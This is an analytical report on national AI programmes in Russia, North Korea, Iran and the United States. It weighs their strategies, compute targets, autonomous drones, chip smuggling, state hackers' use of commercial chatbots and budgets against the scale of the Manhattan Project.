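In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that the leader in artificial intelligence would become "the ruler of the world". People who see an AI arms race often quote the remark, but Putin announced no programme. He was giving a "science lesson" for the start of the school year, according to *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017). Amwal Al Ghad's *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* reports that he also said nobody should have a monopoly on AI, offered to share Russia's know-how and predicted that drones would fight future wars. Russian policy has followed the prediction about drones more closely than the remark about ruling the world.

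### From a school lesson to a presidential commission

Putin's government adopted a national AI strategy in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, notes that the strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and does not present Russia as their competitor in frontier research. The government accepted that Russia has limited access to advanced computing and concentrated on applying AI in industry, government and defence. Most of its 2030 targets are about adoption. For example, 80% of workers should have basic AI skills, and universities should produce 15,500 AI specialists a year, up from about 3,000 in 2022.

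Russia's best-known language models are GigaChat, made by the state-controlled bank Sber, and Alice AI, made by Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine. Sber also hosts AI Journey, the annual conference where Putin often announces AI policy.

Russia's defence ministry created its own AI department in 2022. At its Era technology park, a research site on the Black Sea, engineers train image-recognition programs with software called Platform-GNS. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, defence companies, military bodies and universities can get this software free. Free access suits an army that wants many teams to build recognition tools, whereas Groves kept the Manhattan Project's teams apart and gave each one a part of the same bomb.

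In November 2025 Putin called for a national headquarters that would stand above the ministries and push generative AI into every region and industry. He complained that existing working groups lacked the power to do it. That led him to create a presidential commission by decree on 26 February 2026. Its tasks include developing large models and securing the computing power, chips and electricity to run them, according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*. Infobae's *Putin nombró al jefe del FSB, al ministro de Defensa* (2026) lists the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service, the finance minister and the head of Sber among its members.

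The commission is formally the nearest thing Russia has to a central AI authority, and Bondar sees it as a sign that security officials and favoured companies will run large AI projects together. It first met on 15 May, eleven weeks after the decree, and discussed selling Russian AI abroad and a plan for wider adoption in 2027–2030, according to the Kremlin's Russian-language summary (2026). It planned to meet again in June but did not do so until 15 July. Photographs in the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) show that the head of the online marketplace Wildberries attended the July meeting. This was a slower start than that of the Manhattan Project, where Groves moved to acquire the Tennessee site within two days of taking charge.

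The commission also began with two chairmen, one from the government and one from the president's staff. Kommersant (2026) reports that Putin named another deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko, as a co-chair in November. Several senior politicians can coordinate ministries, but a crash programme needs someone with the power to overrule them.

At AI Journey on the day of that appointment, Putin ordered an update of the national strategy to cover the years to 2036 and said he wanted AI to spread through the whole economy, according to *Наш ценностный код* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency Regnum. He also warned that AI needs enormous investment and that its long-term commercial success is not guaranteed (Moscow 24, 2026). His concern about commercial returns suggests that he no longer expects the winner in AI to rule the world.

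### A small computing target

The 2024 strategy aims to raise Russia's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. About 1,000 H100 chips can provide 1 exaflop at the precision normally used for AI, but it would take roughly 15,000 to 30,000 at the much higher precision used to rank scientific supercomputers.

The planners probably meant the higher precision, because otherwise Russia might already have passed the target through imports alone. Bondar cites reports from 2024 that Indian companies, including drug makers, had sent Russia servers with about $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other advanced components. That sum could have bought roughly 7,000 to 10,000 H100s with their servers.

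| Computing power | H100 chips or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Russia's 2030 target, at AI precision | 1,000 |
| Russia's 2030 target, at supercomputer precision | 15,000–30,000 |
| One year's spending at 0.4% of Russian GDP | 240,000 |
| xAI's stock at the end of 2025 | About 660,000 |

Even on the generous reading, Russia plans to have less than 5% as much computing power in 2030 as one American company had in 2025. Training a single model on the scale of Grok 3, which came out in 2025, would occupy 30,000 H100s for a year. If Russia meant to pass the leaders in general AI, it would have set a much higher target.

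The government may raise the target when it updates the strategy. Interfax (2026) reports that at AI Journey, Putin proposed that the state and private investors share the cost of new data centres and build them beside existing power stations. He regards nuclear power as one of Russia's main advantages. But Russian developers already struggle to get enough electricity in the right places. RB.ru (2026), a business site, reports that modern AI clusters need 50 to 100 megawatts at once and that the existing grid cannot supply that much quickly. By the estimates used earlier, 50 megawatts could run about 38,000 H100s, so one such cluster would exceed the strategy's target for the entire country.

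Russia's spending plans look larger than its computing plans. Under the strategy, companies would invest 850 billion roubles (about $11 billion) a year in AI by 2030. That is slightly more than 0.4% of Russia's GDP, the Manhattan Project's share of US GDP at its peak. However, many separate companies would spend this money on their own businesses, and the total would have to rise to about seven times the strategy's starting figure of 123 billion roubles. The target for the AI services market is only 60 billion roubles, about $760 million.

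Putin also often mentions 11 trillion roubles (about $140 billion), the amount he wants AI to add to the economy by 2030. Treating this target as a budget would overstate Russia's effort many times over.

### What recovered drones show

In *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology, wrote that it was often hard to tell whether Russia's defence ministry had used AI on the battlefield at all. Ukrainian specialists, who take captured drones apart and publish lists of their components, had not yet examined some of the most revealing ones. A powerful chip shows that a drone could run an AI program, while recovered software and the absence of a radio can show more about how the drone works. Advertisements and staged demonstrations are much weaker evidence.

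The Orion, a large reconnaissance and attack drone, shows how far claims about AI can exceed what the hardware supports. Its maker, Kronshtadt, said in 2021 that AI already helped Orion's operators interpret sensor data. The company also promised an aircraft called Grom that would command a swarm of ten smaller drones. Ukrainian examiners found mostly ordinary commercial parts in downed Orions and none of the advanced computing hardware that onboard AI would normally need. Nobody has confirmed that the swarm flew in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

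The Lancet is a better weapon, but its autonomy is also uncertain. This small drone circles until its operator finds a target, then dives into it. The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, says newer versions recognise targets better and can hit fast-moving ones, and it publicised a strike on a Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar's team that the flight path looked as though a person had steered the drone to the end. But a Lancet operator told Russian television that he could switch on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach. ZALA's civilian drones use software called IRRA to inspect pipelines and spot fires, and Bondar suspects Ira is the same software. If so, the Lancet uses AI to help its operator rather than replace him.

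Volunteers designed the Molniya in garages, using foam and plywood, and the first version cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. The operator picks a target on the screen, and if jamming then cuts the radio link, a small onboard computer keeps the drone pointed at the same moving patch of contrast. The computer does not need to identify the target to do this. This account relies largely on Russian press reports, but the function is simple enough to be plausible. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the second version, the Molniya-2, compared with 400 Lancets.

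The strongest evidence of full autonomy comes from the V2U, an attack drone with a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres. Recovered examples contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer small enough for a drone, and reportedly ran YOLOv5, a free program that finds objects in images. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have steered them after launch. They navigate with cameras, a laser altimeter and stored terrain profiles.

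The V2U's recognition software makes it more likely that the drone chooses targets on the way, although a drone without a radio could also be flying to fixed coordinates. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. The evidence that V2Us cooperate is weaker. Painted marks on their wings may help them recognise one another, but this is a guess from photographs. In May 2025 a group of seven reportedly left its planned route, circled over vehicles and civilians, and attacked. Bondar takes this as evidence that the drones decided as a group. But V2Us recovered the following month could still communicate, so a human operator may have been involved.

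### American chips and other countries' models

As of January 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service had listed more than 5,350 foreign components from Russian weapons. Bondar selected 705 drone components that could support AI and found that US-headquartered companies had made more than half of them, including 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. Chinese companies had made less than 9% of the 705. The selection included every processor that could in theory run AI, so many of these parts may have been used for simpler tasks, such as controlling a motor.

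The figures also identify who designed a part, not who sold it to Russia. Restricted electronics reach Russia mainly through China and Hong Kong, often via further middlemen. Russia therefore depends on American designs and on China's willingness to let them through. Sanctions make the parts more expensive and their supply less reliable, but Russian workshops still get Jetson modules, which ordinary companies buy for robots and cameras. Obtaining 100,000 restricted chips for a data centre this way would be far harder.

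Russian developers rely on foreign models too. Putin says the armed forces and security services must use only Russian AI, but CSIS found military developers adapting Meta's Llama, France's Mistral and China's Qwen. Running these models on closed Russian networks protects their data, but they still depend on foreign developers for new versions. Russian military writers rate their country's image recognition as ready for use or close to it, and its language software as experimental and at an early stage. Russia is therefore weaker in language, which is the main basis of the general AI that American and Chinese companies are competing over.

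This has become harder to change since 2022 because many engineers and foreign technology companies have left Russia. Engineers who work for the state are often in Soviet-era institutes that are better at building missiles than software. CSIS describes military software projects that still begin with paper questionnaires, and designers who often start work before they fully know what users need.

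### Volunteers, Rubicon and a new branch of the armed forces

Russia's defence ministry has made up for some of these weaknesses by adopting tools that volunteers invented. One example is Glaz/Groza, a set of programs by unknown developers that links drones to artillery. A drone operator marks a target on the screen, and the software works out its position and sends it to a tablet, which calculates how to aim the gun. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact so that the software can correct the aim. According to CSIS, the system cut the time from spotting a target to hitting it from hours to minutes. The army now teaches it in its academies.

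The ministry did the same with organisations. In August 2024 it founded Rubicon, a combat unit and training centre that absorbed experienced volunteer drone teams. Rubicon's operators fought at the front, set up local drone schools and attacked Ukrainian drone crews' antennas. In 2025 Russia made it the leading formation of a new branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. The branch's deputy head says that drones carry out up to 80% of fire missions, though he has an interest in giving a high figure.

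Russian forces' reliance on improvised tools has caused problems. Soldiers used AlpineQuest, a hiking app, to plan attacks until somebody circulated a version with spyware that revealed their locations. They also coordinated drone crews over Discord, an American chat service for gamers, which the Russian government then banned. In early 2025, Russian military scholars judged that their country was still one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

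### Whether Russia can do without frontier models

Some analysts think war has given Russia an advantage that larger computing budgets cannot buy. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, argues that American procurement cannot keep up with how quickly Russia adapts on the battlefield. In CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, Bondar says that military AI capabilities "cannot be built, can only be grown".

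The process she has in mind needs little computing power. Since mid-2025 the ministry has collected drone footage and strike results in a central database that links each video to the pilot's personal number. Engineers can train recognition software on the footage. Crews then try the new version within weeks or months, and their videos show where it fails. The Chinese army has no comparable combat data of its own.

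This argument is convincing for drones, provided the enemy's vehicles and tactics do not change faster than the software. But Ukraine has had the same urgency and similar data, and has often been ahead. Urgency may explain why both countries have moved quickly, but it has not given Russia a lead over Ukraine. Russia's particular strength seems to be mass production and training once a system works. Videos of tanks would also be little use for training a general model to write software or do research, so success with drones does not bring Russia much closer to AGI.

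Russia does not need full autonomy soon for AI to be useful. Bendett told Fox News that Russian developers imagine a "slow evolution" towards as little human involvement as possible. The Molniya drone can finish an attack after losing its radio link, which is one small step in that direction.

### The AI strategy and the drone effort compared

| Feature | National AI strategy | Wartime drone effort |
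|---|---|---|
| One defined product | No: adoption across the economy | Partly: clear tasks, but many types of drone |
| One authority | Partly: a commission with several chairs | Partly: the ministry chooses what to expand, but others often design it |
| Concentrated resources | No: many companies and projects | Probably, but with no published total |
| Priority over other claims | Weak | Probably strong: drones have their own branch of the armed forces |
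| Secrecy | Partly: military work is classified | Partly: developers discuss much of their work on Telegram |
| Aim of beating a rival | Weak: independence matters more | Yes: Ukraine |

The drone effort is closer to a crash programme than the AI strategy is, mainly because it has an enemy to beat and a practical test of success. The goal, a drone that can cross a jammed front line and hit a vehicle, is fairly well defined. But AI is only one part of the effort, and the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, has said he is fully satisfied with decentralised production and "garage-level development".

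Groves paid for rival methods at full scale before he knew which would work, whereas Russia's ministry often waits until a design by volunteers has proved effective in combat and then pays for mass production. This is a sensible way to find a good $300 drone, because failures cost very little. It would not produce a frontier model, which requires someone to commit billions of dollars to chips and power before there is anything to test.

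A more centralised project could exist inside the State Armament Programme, the classified ten-year plan for new weapons. In June 2025 Putin ordered that the next version make wide use of AI. A secret project would most plausibly produce a better autonomous drone or a system that connects drones, artillery and commanders, since Russia already has the data and enough chips for either. A secret attempt to overtake the American companies would need many times the computing power that Russia openly plans to have in 2030.

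## North Korea and Iran: small programmes under sanctions

North Korea and Iran are much poorer than Russia, and sanctions stop both from openly buying advanced AI chips. Their governments still call AI a priority for their armed forces, and they announce AI weapons faster than outsiders can verify them. Both countries' hackers also use American chatbots effectively, but this costs very little and is weak evidence that either state could build a comparable model.

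### North Korea's published research

The most complete public survey is 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), which Hyuk Kim compiled from scientific journals, state media and company advertisements. Programmers in Pyongyang produced Eunbyul, a Go program, in 1998. Researchers later used machine learning to predict droughts and air pollution and to monitor vibration in hydroelectric turbines.

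North Korea founded an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and the institute has belonged to the Ministry of Information Industry since 2021. Competition between agencies had previously held the work back, so even this dictatorship did not automatically have a single authority over AI. North Korean companies now advertise phones with face and voice recognition, as well as surveillance cameras with similar software.

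The most clearly military paper in the survey dates from 2022 and describes a wargame that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn rewards. The program earned rewards for winning the battle, for the share of its artillery shells that hit the enemy, and for how long it survived. These rules suggest a small artillery fight rather than a whole war, and Hyuk Kim considers the country's simulations embryonic. But the paper cites a Chinese military researcher's work on air combat, so its authors may have had larger ambitions.

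Journals contain only what the state lets its scientists publish, and Hyuk Kim warns that any estimate of current abilities is extremely speculative. Some of the links he draws between people are also uncertain. For example, he connects the wargame's lead author to Chinese co-authors through a publication database that lists someone of the same name at Kim Il Sung University.

If the match is right, the two sides published together between 2018 and 2020. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) points out that a UN resolution has prohibited scientific cooperation with North Korea since November 2016. Cloud computing is another gap in the sanctions, because a researcher using a false identity could rent powerful chips abroad without any hardware crossing the border.

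South Korean intelligence saw signs in 2024 that North Korea was trying to develop its own generative AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. This effort could mean training a small model or merely adapting a foreign one.

### Kim Jong Un's drones

Kim Jong Un ordered mass production of suicide attack drones in November 2024. In March 2025 he watched tests of versions that state media described as AI-equipped, and he called for a long-term national programme, according to Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un supervises test of AI suicide drones* (2025). That September he attended a test of the Kumsong series of attack drones and again ordered faster work on AI.

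The evidence for AI in these drones is mostly official photographs and statements. Yu Yong-weon, a South Korean lawmaker and former defence journalist, thinks the Kumsong may have a rudimentary ability to recognise shapes, because one accurately hit a model of an American Stryker armoured vehicle (The Korea Daily's *North Korea tests new suicide drone weapons, some possibly AI-powered*). He may be right, but a pilot watching through the drone's camera could have hit the same target. Outsiders learned a lot about Russia's V2U by examining recovered drones, and they cannot do the same here without recovering one.

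Russia has probably helped North Korea. Analysts quoted in the BBC's *N Korea's Kim inspects test of 'AI suicide attack drones'* thought so in March 2025, and the treaty the two countries signed in June 2024 covers cooperation on AI. North Korea has also sent more than 16,000 personnel to Russia since October 2024, and South Korean intelligence says they have gained experience in drone and electronic warfare. They may bring home knowledge of which drones fail under jamming, which is hard to learn on a test range. Russia could also pass on some of the small Nvidia computers it obtains for its own drones, which would be powerful enough for simple target recognition.

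Kim's language became stronger in 2026. In September he toured munitions factories and called for more AI in both offensive and defensive weapons, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Bulgarian site Actualno. At a drone exhibition in October he demanded "absolute superiority" in drone technology (*Kim Jong Un urges drone dominance as North Korea fires missiles, rockets* (2026)). Dir.bg reports that he also told scientists their results in drones and military AI should match the country's nuclear progress, which suggests he thinks they do not match it yet.

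### Hackers and hired programmers

There is better evidence of how North Koreans use other people's AI. Thousands of the country's programmers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false names and send their wages home. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes one who, during a video interview with an AI company, copied the live subtitles into a language model and used its answers to reply to technical questions. About 20 other companies showed interest in him the same day, all for jobs in AI development.

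From the third quarter of 2025, investigators also saw more fake faces and altered voices in these schemes. This account relies on an investigator's unpublished observations, but other evidence supports the general picture. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report covered employment fraud and North Korean operatives who misused Claude, according to The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025).

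North Korea's hacking groups use language models to write convincing emails and to write and debug malicious code. They don't need to train a model for any of this. 38 North finds that the country's operators often prefer "the path of least resistance over original development", for example by taking free code from the internet and changing it slightly.

Daily NK's *N. Korea ramps up cyber offensive* says Kim Jong Un ordered military intelligence to set up Research Centre 227 in late February 2025. The centre would develop AI-based methods of stealing information, automate the analysis of what hackers collect, and give teams abroad round-the-clock support. It would start with about 90 graduates in programming, automation and information security.

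This report comes from a single unnamed source inside North Korea, and later accounts that mention the centre may not be independent confirmation. If the report is accurate, the centre is a serious threat to banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, since 90 good programmers can write a lot of hacking software. But it is small by the standards of AI companies, and its reported tasks do not include building a general model.

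### What a North Korean crash programme looks like

North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes show what the state does when it concentrates on a technology. Its plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon started up in 1986. The government froze the reactor from 1994 to 2002 under an agreement with the United States, but secretly pursued uranium enrichment. In 1998, during a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, it launched a long-range rocket over Japan. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006. By the end of 2017 it had tested six in total and flown missiles that could probably reach the American mainland.

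These programmes set out to build specific products, national leaders controlled them directly, and they had first claim on scarce resources. They took much longer than the Manhattan Project, so it was their priority that made them crash programmes, not their speed. They aimed to deter the United States rather than to build a better arsenal than it had.

An old-fashioned nuclear weapon can still destroy a city, however many better ones the enemy has. North Korea could therefore copy a technology from the 1940s and become much safer from invasion. A language model as good as the best of 2023 would have some uses, but it would not protect North Korea in the same way, because other countries would have had better models for years.

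North Korea's claims about military AI are also harder to verify than its nuclear and missile tests. Foreign seismometers detected the nuclear tests and foreign radars tracked the missiles, but Kim can announce an AI drone without giving outsiders anything comparable to measure.

### Iran's plan and its vanishing organisation

Iran has published more ambitious AI plans than North Korea. In November 2021 Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, urged the country to become one of the world's top ten in AI. The roadmap that followed set 2032 as the deadline. It called for $8 billion of investment and 600,000 trained specialists, and projected that AI would provide 12% of GDP, according to Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025). Iran could meet the top-ten goal by ranking tenth, so the plan did not require it to overtake the leading countries.

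Iran's caretaker president, Mohammad Mokhber, opened a National AI Organisation in July 2024 (Iran Daily's *Iran launches National AI Organization*). It reported to the president but lacked powers like those Leslie Groves had over the Manhattan Project. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, said it would plan and oversee AI work rather than intervene directly (CISTC's *Iran vice president for science says cabinet drafting charter*).

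The organisation lasted ten months. On 13 May 2025 the cabinet shelved it and approved an AI headquarters under Afshin's office instead. Filterwatch's *Control Over Innovation* (2025) reports that four days later parliament gave general approval to a bill to restore the organisation. Eghtesad Online's *Iran to launch national artificial intelligence organization* (2025) reports a further vote in October to re-create it as an independent body under the president. The new version would have to use existing resources, according to IMNA's *Iran Establishes Independent National Artificial Intelligence Organization Under Presidential Supervision*.

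Estimates of Iran's AI spending vary. Recorded Future found initial budgets ranging from $50 million to about $100 million. In January 2025, the country's National Development Fund agreed to provide another $15.6 million in grants and $100 million in loans. That April, the communications minister put Iran's investment at less than $50 million, compared with $1.4 billion in the United Arab Emirates and about $20 billion in Saudi Arabia. Recorded Future puts the Saudi figure at only $2 billion, so these comparisons are rough, but Iran is far behind by either estimate.

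Iran's falling currency also makes its budgets hard to state in dollars. Recorded Future's report lists one budget of 3.5 trillion tomans as $83 million. At the exchange rate in bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap* (2025), it would have been worth about $42 million by May 2025.

Iran also wants to make its own chips. The Sahand project, announced in December 2024, would start by producing silicon that is 99.9999999% pure. Satellite images taken before the announcement show a very large new building beside a glass and silica factory in the area, but they cannot show what the building is for. Iran would still have to print circuits on the silicon, and China has spent many years and far more money trying to do that at the most advanced level without foreign machines.

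Iran depends on whatever chips it can import. A data centre with AI chips began pilot operation at a technology park near Tehran in May 2025, but electricity shortages will make it hard to build large data centres. Skilled labour is another constraint. In a 2021 survey, half of those in Iran's start-up community and 44% of graduates said they planned to emigrate.

### Missile claims and two wars

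The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, makes the boldest claims. At a naval exercise in January 2025, its drones carried missiles that state media called artificially intelligent. Its navy claimed to have more than 2,600 AI-enhanced pieces of equipment, and its missiles could supposedly lock on to moving targets by themselves. *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (August 2026), published by the state broadcaster Press TV, added claims of coordinated swarms and integrated air defence.

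Recorded Future judged in April 2025 that Iran had very likely tried to put AI into its weapons, but that its use of AI in operations remained "unproven". Locking on to a moving target is poor evidence of advanced AI, because Russia's cheap Molniya drone can do it without recognising the target. The figure of 2,600 is also weak evidence unless the navy explains what it counted.

Since then Iran has fought two wars with Israel and the United States, one that lasted twelve days in June 2025 and another that began in late February 2026. Hossein Taeb, the head of the Basij militia, says that AI helped detect ships near the Strait of Hormuz and made missiles more accurate, and that this contributed to American ships moving farther away (Tehran Times' *AI has enhanced Iran’s intelligence and targeting capabilities*). But ordinary missiles and drones would also give ships good reason to keep their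 distance. To confirm his claim, analysts would need recovered guidance computers, or evidence that missiles with the AI software hit their targets more often than the same missiles without it.

The wars probably damaged Iran's research more than they helped it. Taeb says the attackers killed scientists in 2025 and extended their attacks to researchers in other fields in 2026. The second war also began just before the government had planned to release its national AI platform to the public, in about March 2026.

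The first war did not lead to a surge in AI funding. In September 2025 a parliamentary committee approved a bill that would give the armed forces billions from oil revenue, frozen foreign assets and air transit fees, according to Iran International. A month later, parliament voted to revive the AI organisation on the condition that it use existing resources. A government that saw AI as its best chance of survival would probably have given the organisation new money.

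The Iranian state appears to use AI extensively at home. The judiciary has a system called Tenad, trained on more than 110 million court decisions, to help judges find conflicting rulings. In October 2026 the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, called on the police to use more AI in data analysis (The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026)). Such tools can make a government harder to overthrow without giving it any advantage over a foreign army.

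### American models in Iranian hands

Iranian hackers, like North Korean ones, use commercial models to save time. Iran International's *Iran’s military increasingly turns to ChatGPT and other AI tools* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that Iranian-linked groups used ChatGPT, Gemini and similar tools to improve fraudulent emails, write malicious code, look for weaknesses in networks and invent online personas. Such personas are also useful for propaganda. Recorded Future (2026) describes influence operations that exaggerate Iran's military success and fabricate support for the regime.

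The companies that own the models have some of the best evidence, because they can see what users ask. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, Iranian users used Claude to help build a browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Others used it for research into targeting American naval forces.

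The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* describes a group in Yemen, in territory held by Iran's Houthi allies, that used Claude to develop guidance software for weapons. Its rocket test apparently failed, and Anthropic found no evidence of a working weapon. But the group also used Claude to investigate the failure and built a set of simulation tools that would work offline, so it could keep using them even if Anthropic closed its accounts.

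These reports do not cover people who download open-weight models (those with published weights), because the developers cannot monitor these users or cut off their access. Iranian use of AI is therefore almost certainly wider than the company reports show, although nobody can say by how much.

### What each state could afford

The earlier benchmark of 0.4% of GDP comes to about $1.4 billion a year for Iran and $120 million for North Korea. North Korea has published no AI budget. Iran's development fund promised $115.6 million, mostly in loans, which is less than a tenth of Iran's benchmark. The roadmap's planned $8 billion would be close to Manhattan Project scale, at about 0.3% of GDP a year if Iran invested it evenly over eight years.

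North Korea has more cash available than its official economy suggests. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The theft was worth about 5% of the country's GDP. The table shows roughly what these sums would buy at the data-centre prices used earlier, and how long the chips would take to train a model on the scale of Grok 3 (2025).

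| Source of money | Amount | H100 chips, with data centre | Time to train Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's development fund, January 2025 | $116 million | 2,800 | 11 years |
| Iran, 0.4% of GDP | $1.4 billion | 34,000 | 11 months |
| North Korea, 0.4% of GDP | $120 million | 3,000 | 11 years |
| The Bybit theft | $1.5 billion | 36,000 | 11 months |

In practice both states would get fewer chips. Smugglers charge extra, thieves lose part of what they steal when they launder it, and a cluster of 36,000 H100s needs about 47 megawatts of reliable electricity. Still, North Korea could apparently pay for a sizeable cluster if it made one a high enough priority. There is no public sign that it has built one, and it has other uses for the money, including its nuclear weapons.

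| Feature | North Korean nuclear weapons and missiles | North Korean AI | Iranian AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defined product | Yes | Partly: attack drones and hacking tools | No: targets for the whole economy, plus many weapons |
| One authority | Yes | Unclear: Kim gives orders, but no AI chief is known | No: cabinet and parliament disagree about who should lead |
| Concentrated resources | Yes | No public sign | No |
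| Priority over other claims | Yes | Claimed for military AI | Weak |
| Secrecy | Partly: Kim publicises the results | Yes for hacking, less for drones | Partly |
| Aim of beating a rival | Partly: deterrence comes first | Partly | Weak: a top-ten ranking |

### Whether a small state can leapfrog

The best argument for leapfrogging is that a poor state can build on models that richer states have paid to develop. North Korean engineers could, for instance, download a foreign image-recognition model and briefly train it further on pictures of South Korean tanks. Hyuk Kim warns about this method, called transfer learning, because it needs far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch. Hackers can also make enormous returns on a small investment, as the Bybit theft shows.

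AI can make a small state more dangerous without letting it overtake a leader. Attackers do have an advantage in hacking, since they need to find only one hole and defenders have to close them all. Even so, an open model gives North Korea the same starting point as everyone else, and South Korea and the United States can adapt that model with better data and run it on many more chips.

A stolen password or fraudulent account can give access to a better model than the open ones, but only until the company notices. The company's restrictions still apply, and the user never gets the weights. North Korea's remote workers might get them. Some have their superiors' permission to steal their employers' technology, and some look specifically for jobs in AI. If one of them obtained the weights of a frontier model, the country could match the leaders in a day.

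Keeping up would be much harder, because a stolen model soon goes out of date. It might help North Korea with its own research, but those in the lead would have the same help and far more computing power. To pass them, North Korea would need an idea they lacked and enough chips to test it at scale. A small laboratory can have a good idea, but neither state has shown one that would change frontier AI, and Iran is losing many of the people most likely to have one.

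Small states have a better chance of getting ahead in narrow fields that the leaders neglect. Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone is slow and technically simple, but so cheap that Russia began making its own version and American forces fielded a similar drone in 2025. Iran got ahead by accepting a weapon that richer armed forces would have considered too crude. The basic Shahed flies to preset coordinates, so it does not need AI to find its target.

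A state that cannot catch up can also try to slow its rivals down. Iranian retaliatory strikes hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates in 2026, according to The Soufan Center (2026). Most American computing power is far out of range of Iran's missiles, but companies and governments building data centres in the Gulf now have to plan for air defence.

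## The United States: private spending and government projects

American politicians invoke the Manhattan Project more often than anyone else, and American spending on AI now exceeds spending on the bomb programme, even as a share of the economy. But most of the money comes from private companies, which compete with one another for customers. The government uses the language of a national race for two of its own efforts, the Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force, but neither directs the companies that build frontier models.

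### What the companies spend

Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI-related investment in data centres, hardware and networking equipment was about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That is about twice the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4%. Epoch AI's overview page gives a figure of 1.4%, but this seems to cover all computing infrastructure, which was already about 0.7% of GDP before the boom.

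Juniewicz separated AI from ordinary office computing by extending the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and counting everything above it as AI. The estimate would be wrong if other businesses' computer spending had departed from that trend. It also leaves out what American companies build abroad, which is one reason it is far below the worldwide total. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

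Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it to other businesses and use some to choose which adverts and posts people see. OpenAI, which rents most of its chips, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the compute then in operation. Rivals also rent chips to each other, whereas in a crash programme an official like Groves would have reassigned them. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second.

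### The gap with China

Comparisons with China often use figures for private investment. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times as much as the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones. These figures cover venture capital and similar funding, so they leave out what established companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on their data centres. They also overlap with the infrastructure figures, because a start-up may pass the money it raises to a cloud company that spends it on chips.

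The ratio also omits Chinese state money. State-guided funds put an average of nearly $8 billion a year into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and adding that would cut the ratio to roughly 14 to 1. State bank loans and local subsidies would narrow the gap further. Rhodium Group's infrastructure comparison is a better guide to computing power, and it implies that the United States builds five to seven times as much as China.

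The American government's spending is small compared with either figure. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in public AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, or 7% of what private investors supplied in 2025 alone. The count relies on public records, so it probably misses classified work.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and told the Energy Department to lead it. The department would be a natural choice to lead a new Manhattan Project, because its 17 national laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) puts the department's available scientific and technical workforce at about 40,000.

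The main product is a computing platform that connects the laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments with AI models. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the mission's larger aim is to double American scientific productivity within a decade. Engineers can tell whether the platform works, but there is no agreed measure of scientific productivity, so it would be hard to say when the mission had succeeded.

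The Genesis Mission's director, Darío Gil, does not describe it as a race to AGI. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he complains that people focus too much on the AI. He wants physicists and engineers to work out what AI can do for their fields. But he sees China as a rival, and warned in April 2026 that the United States must not fall behind it in AI-enabled science.

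The Department of Energy began with $320 million for a shared science cloud, a group developing AI models and related projects. It then offered $293 million to teams that would apply AI to problems in fields such as nuclear energy and biotechnology. By October it had chosen 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). If it spends only the $293 million on them, each will get about $1 million on average.

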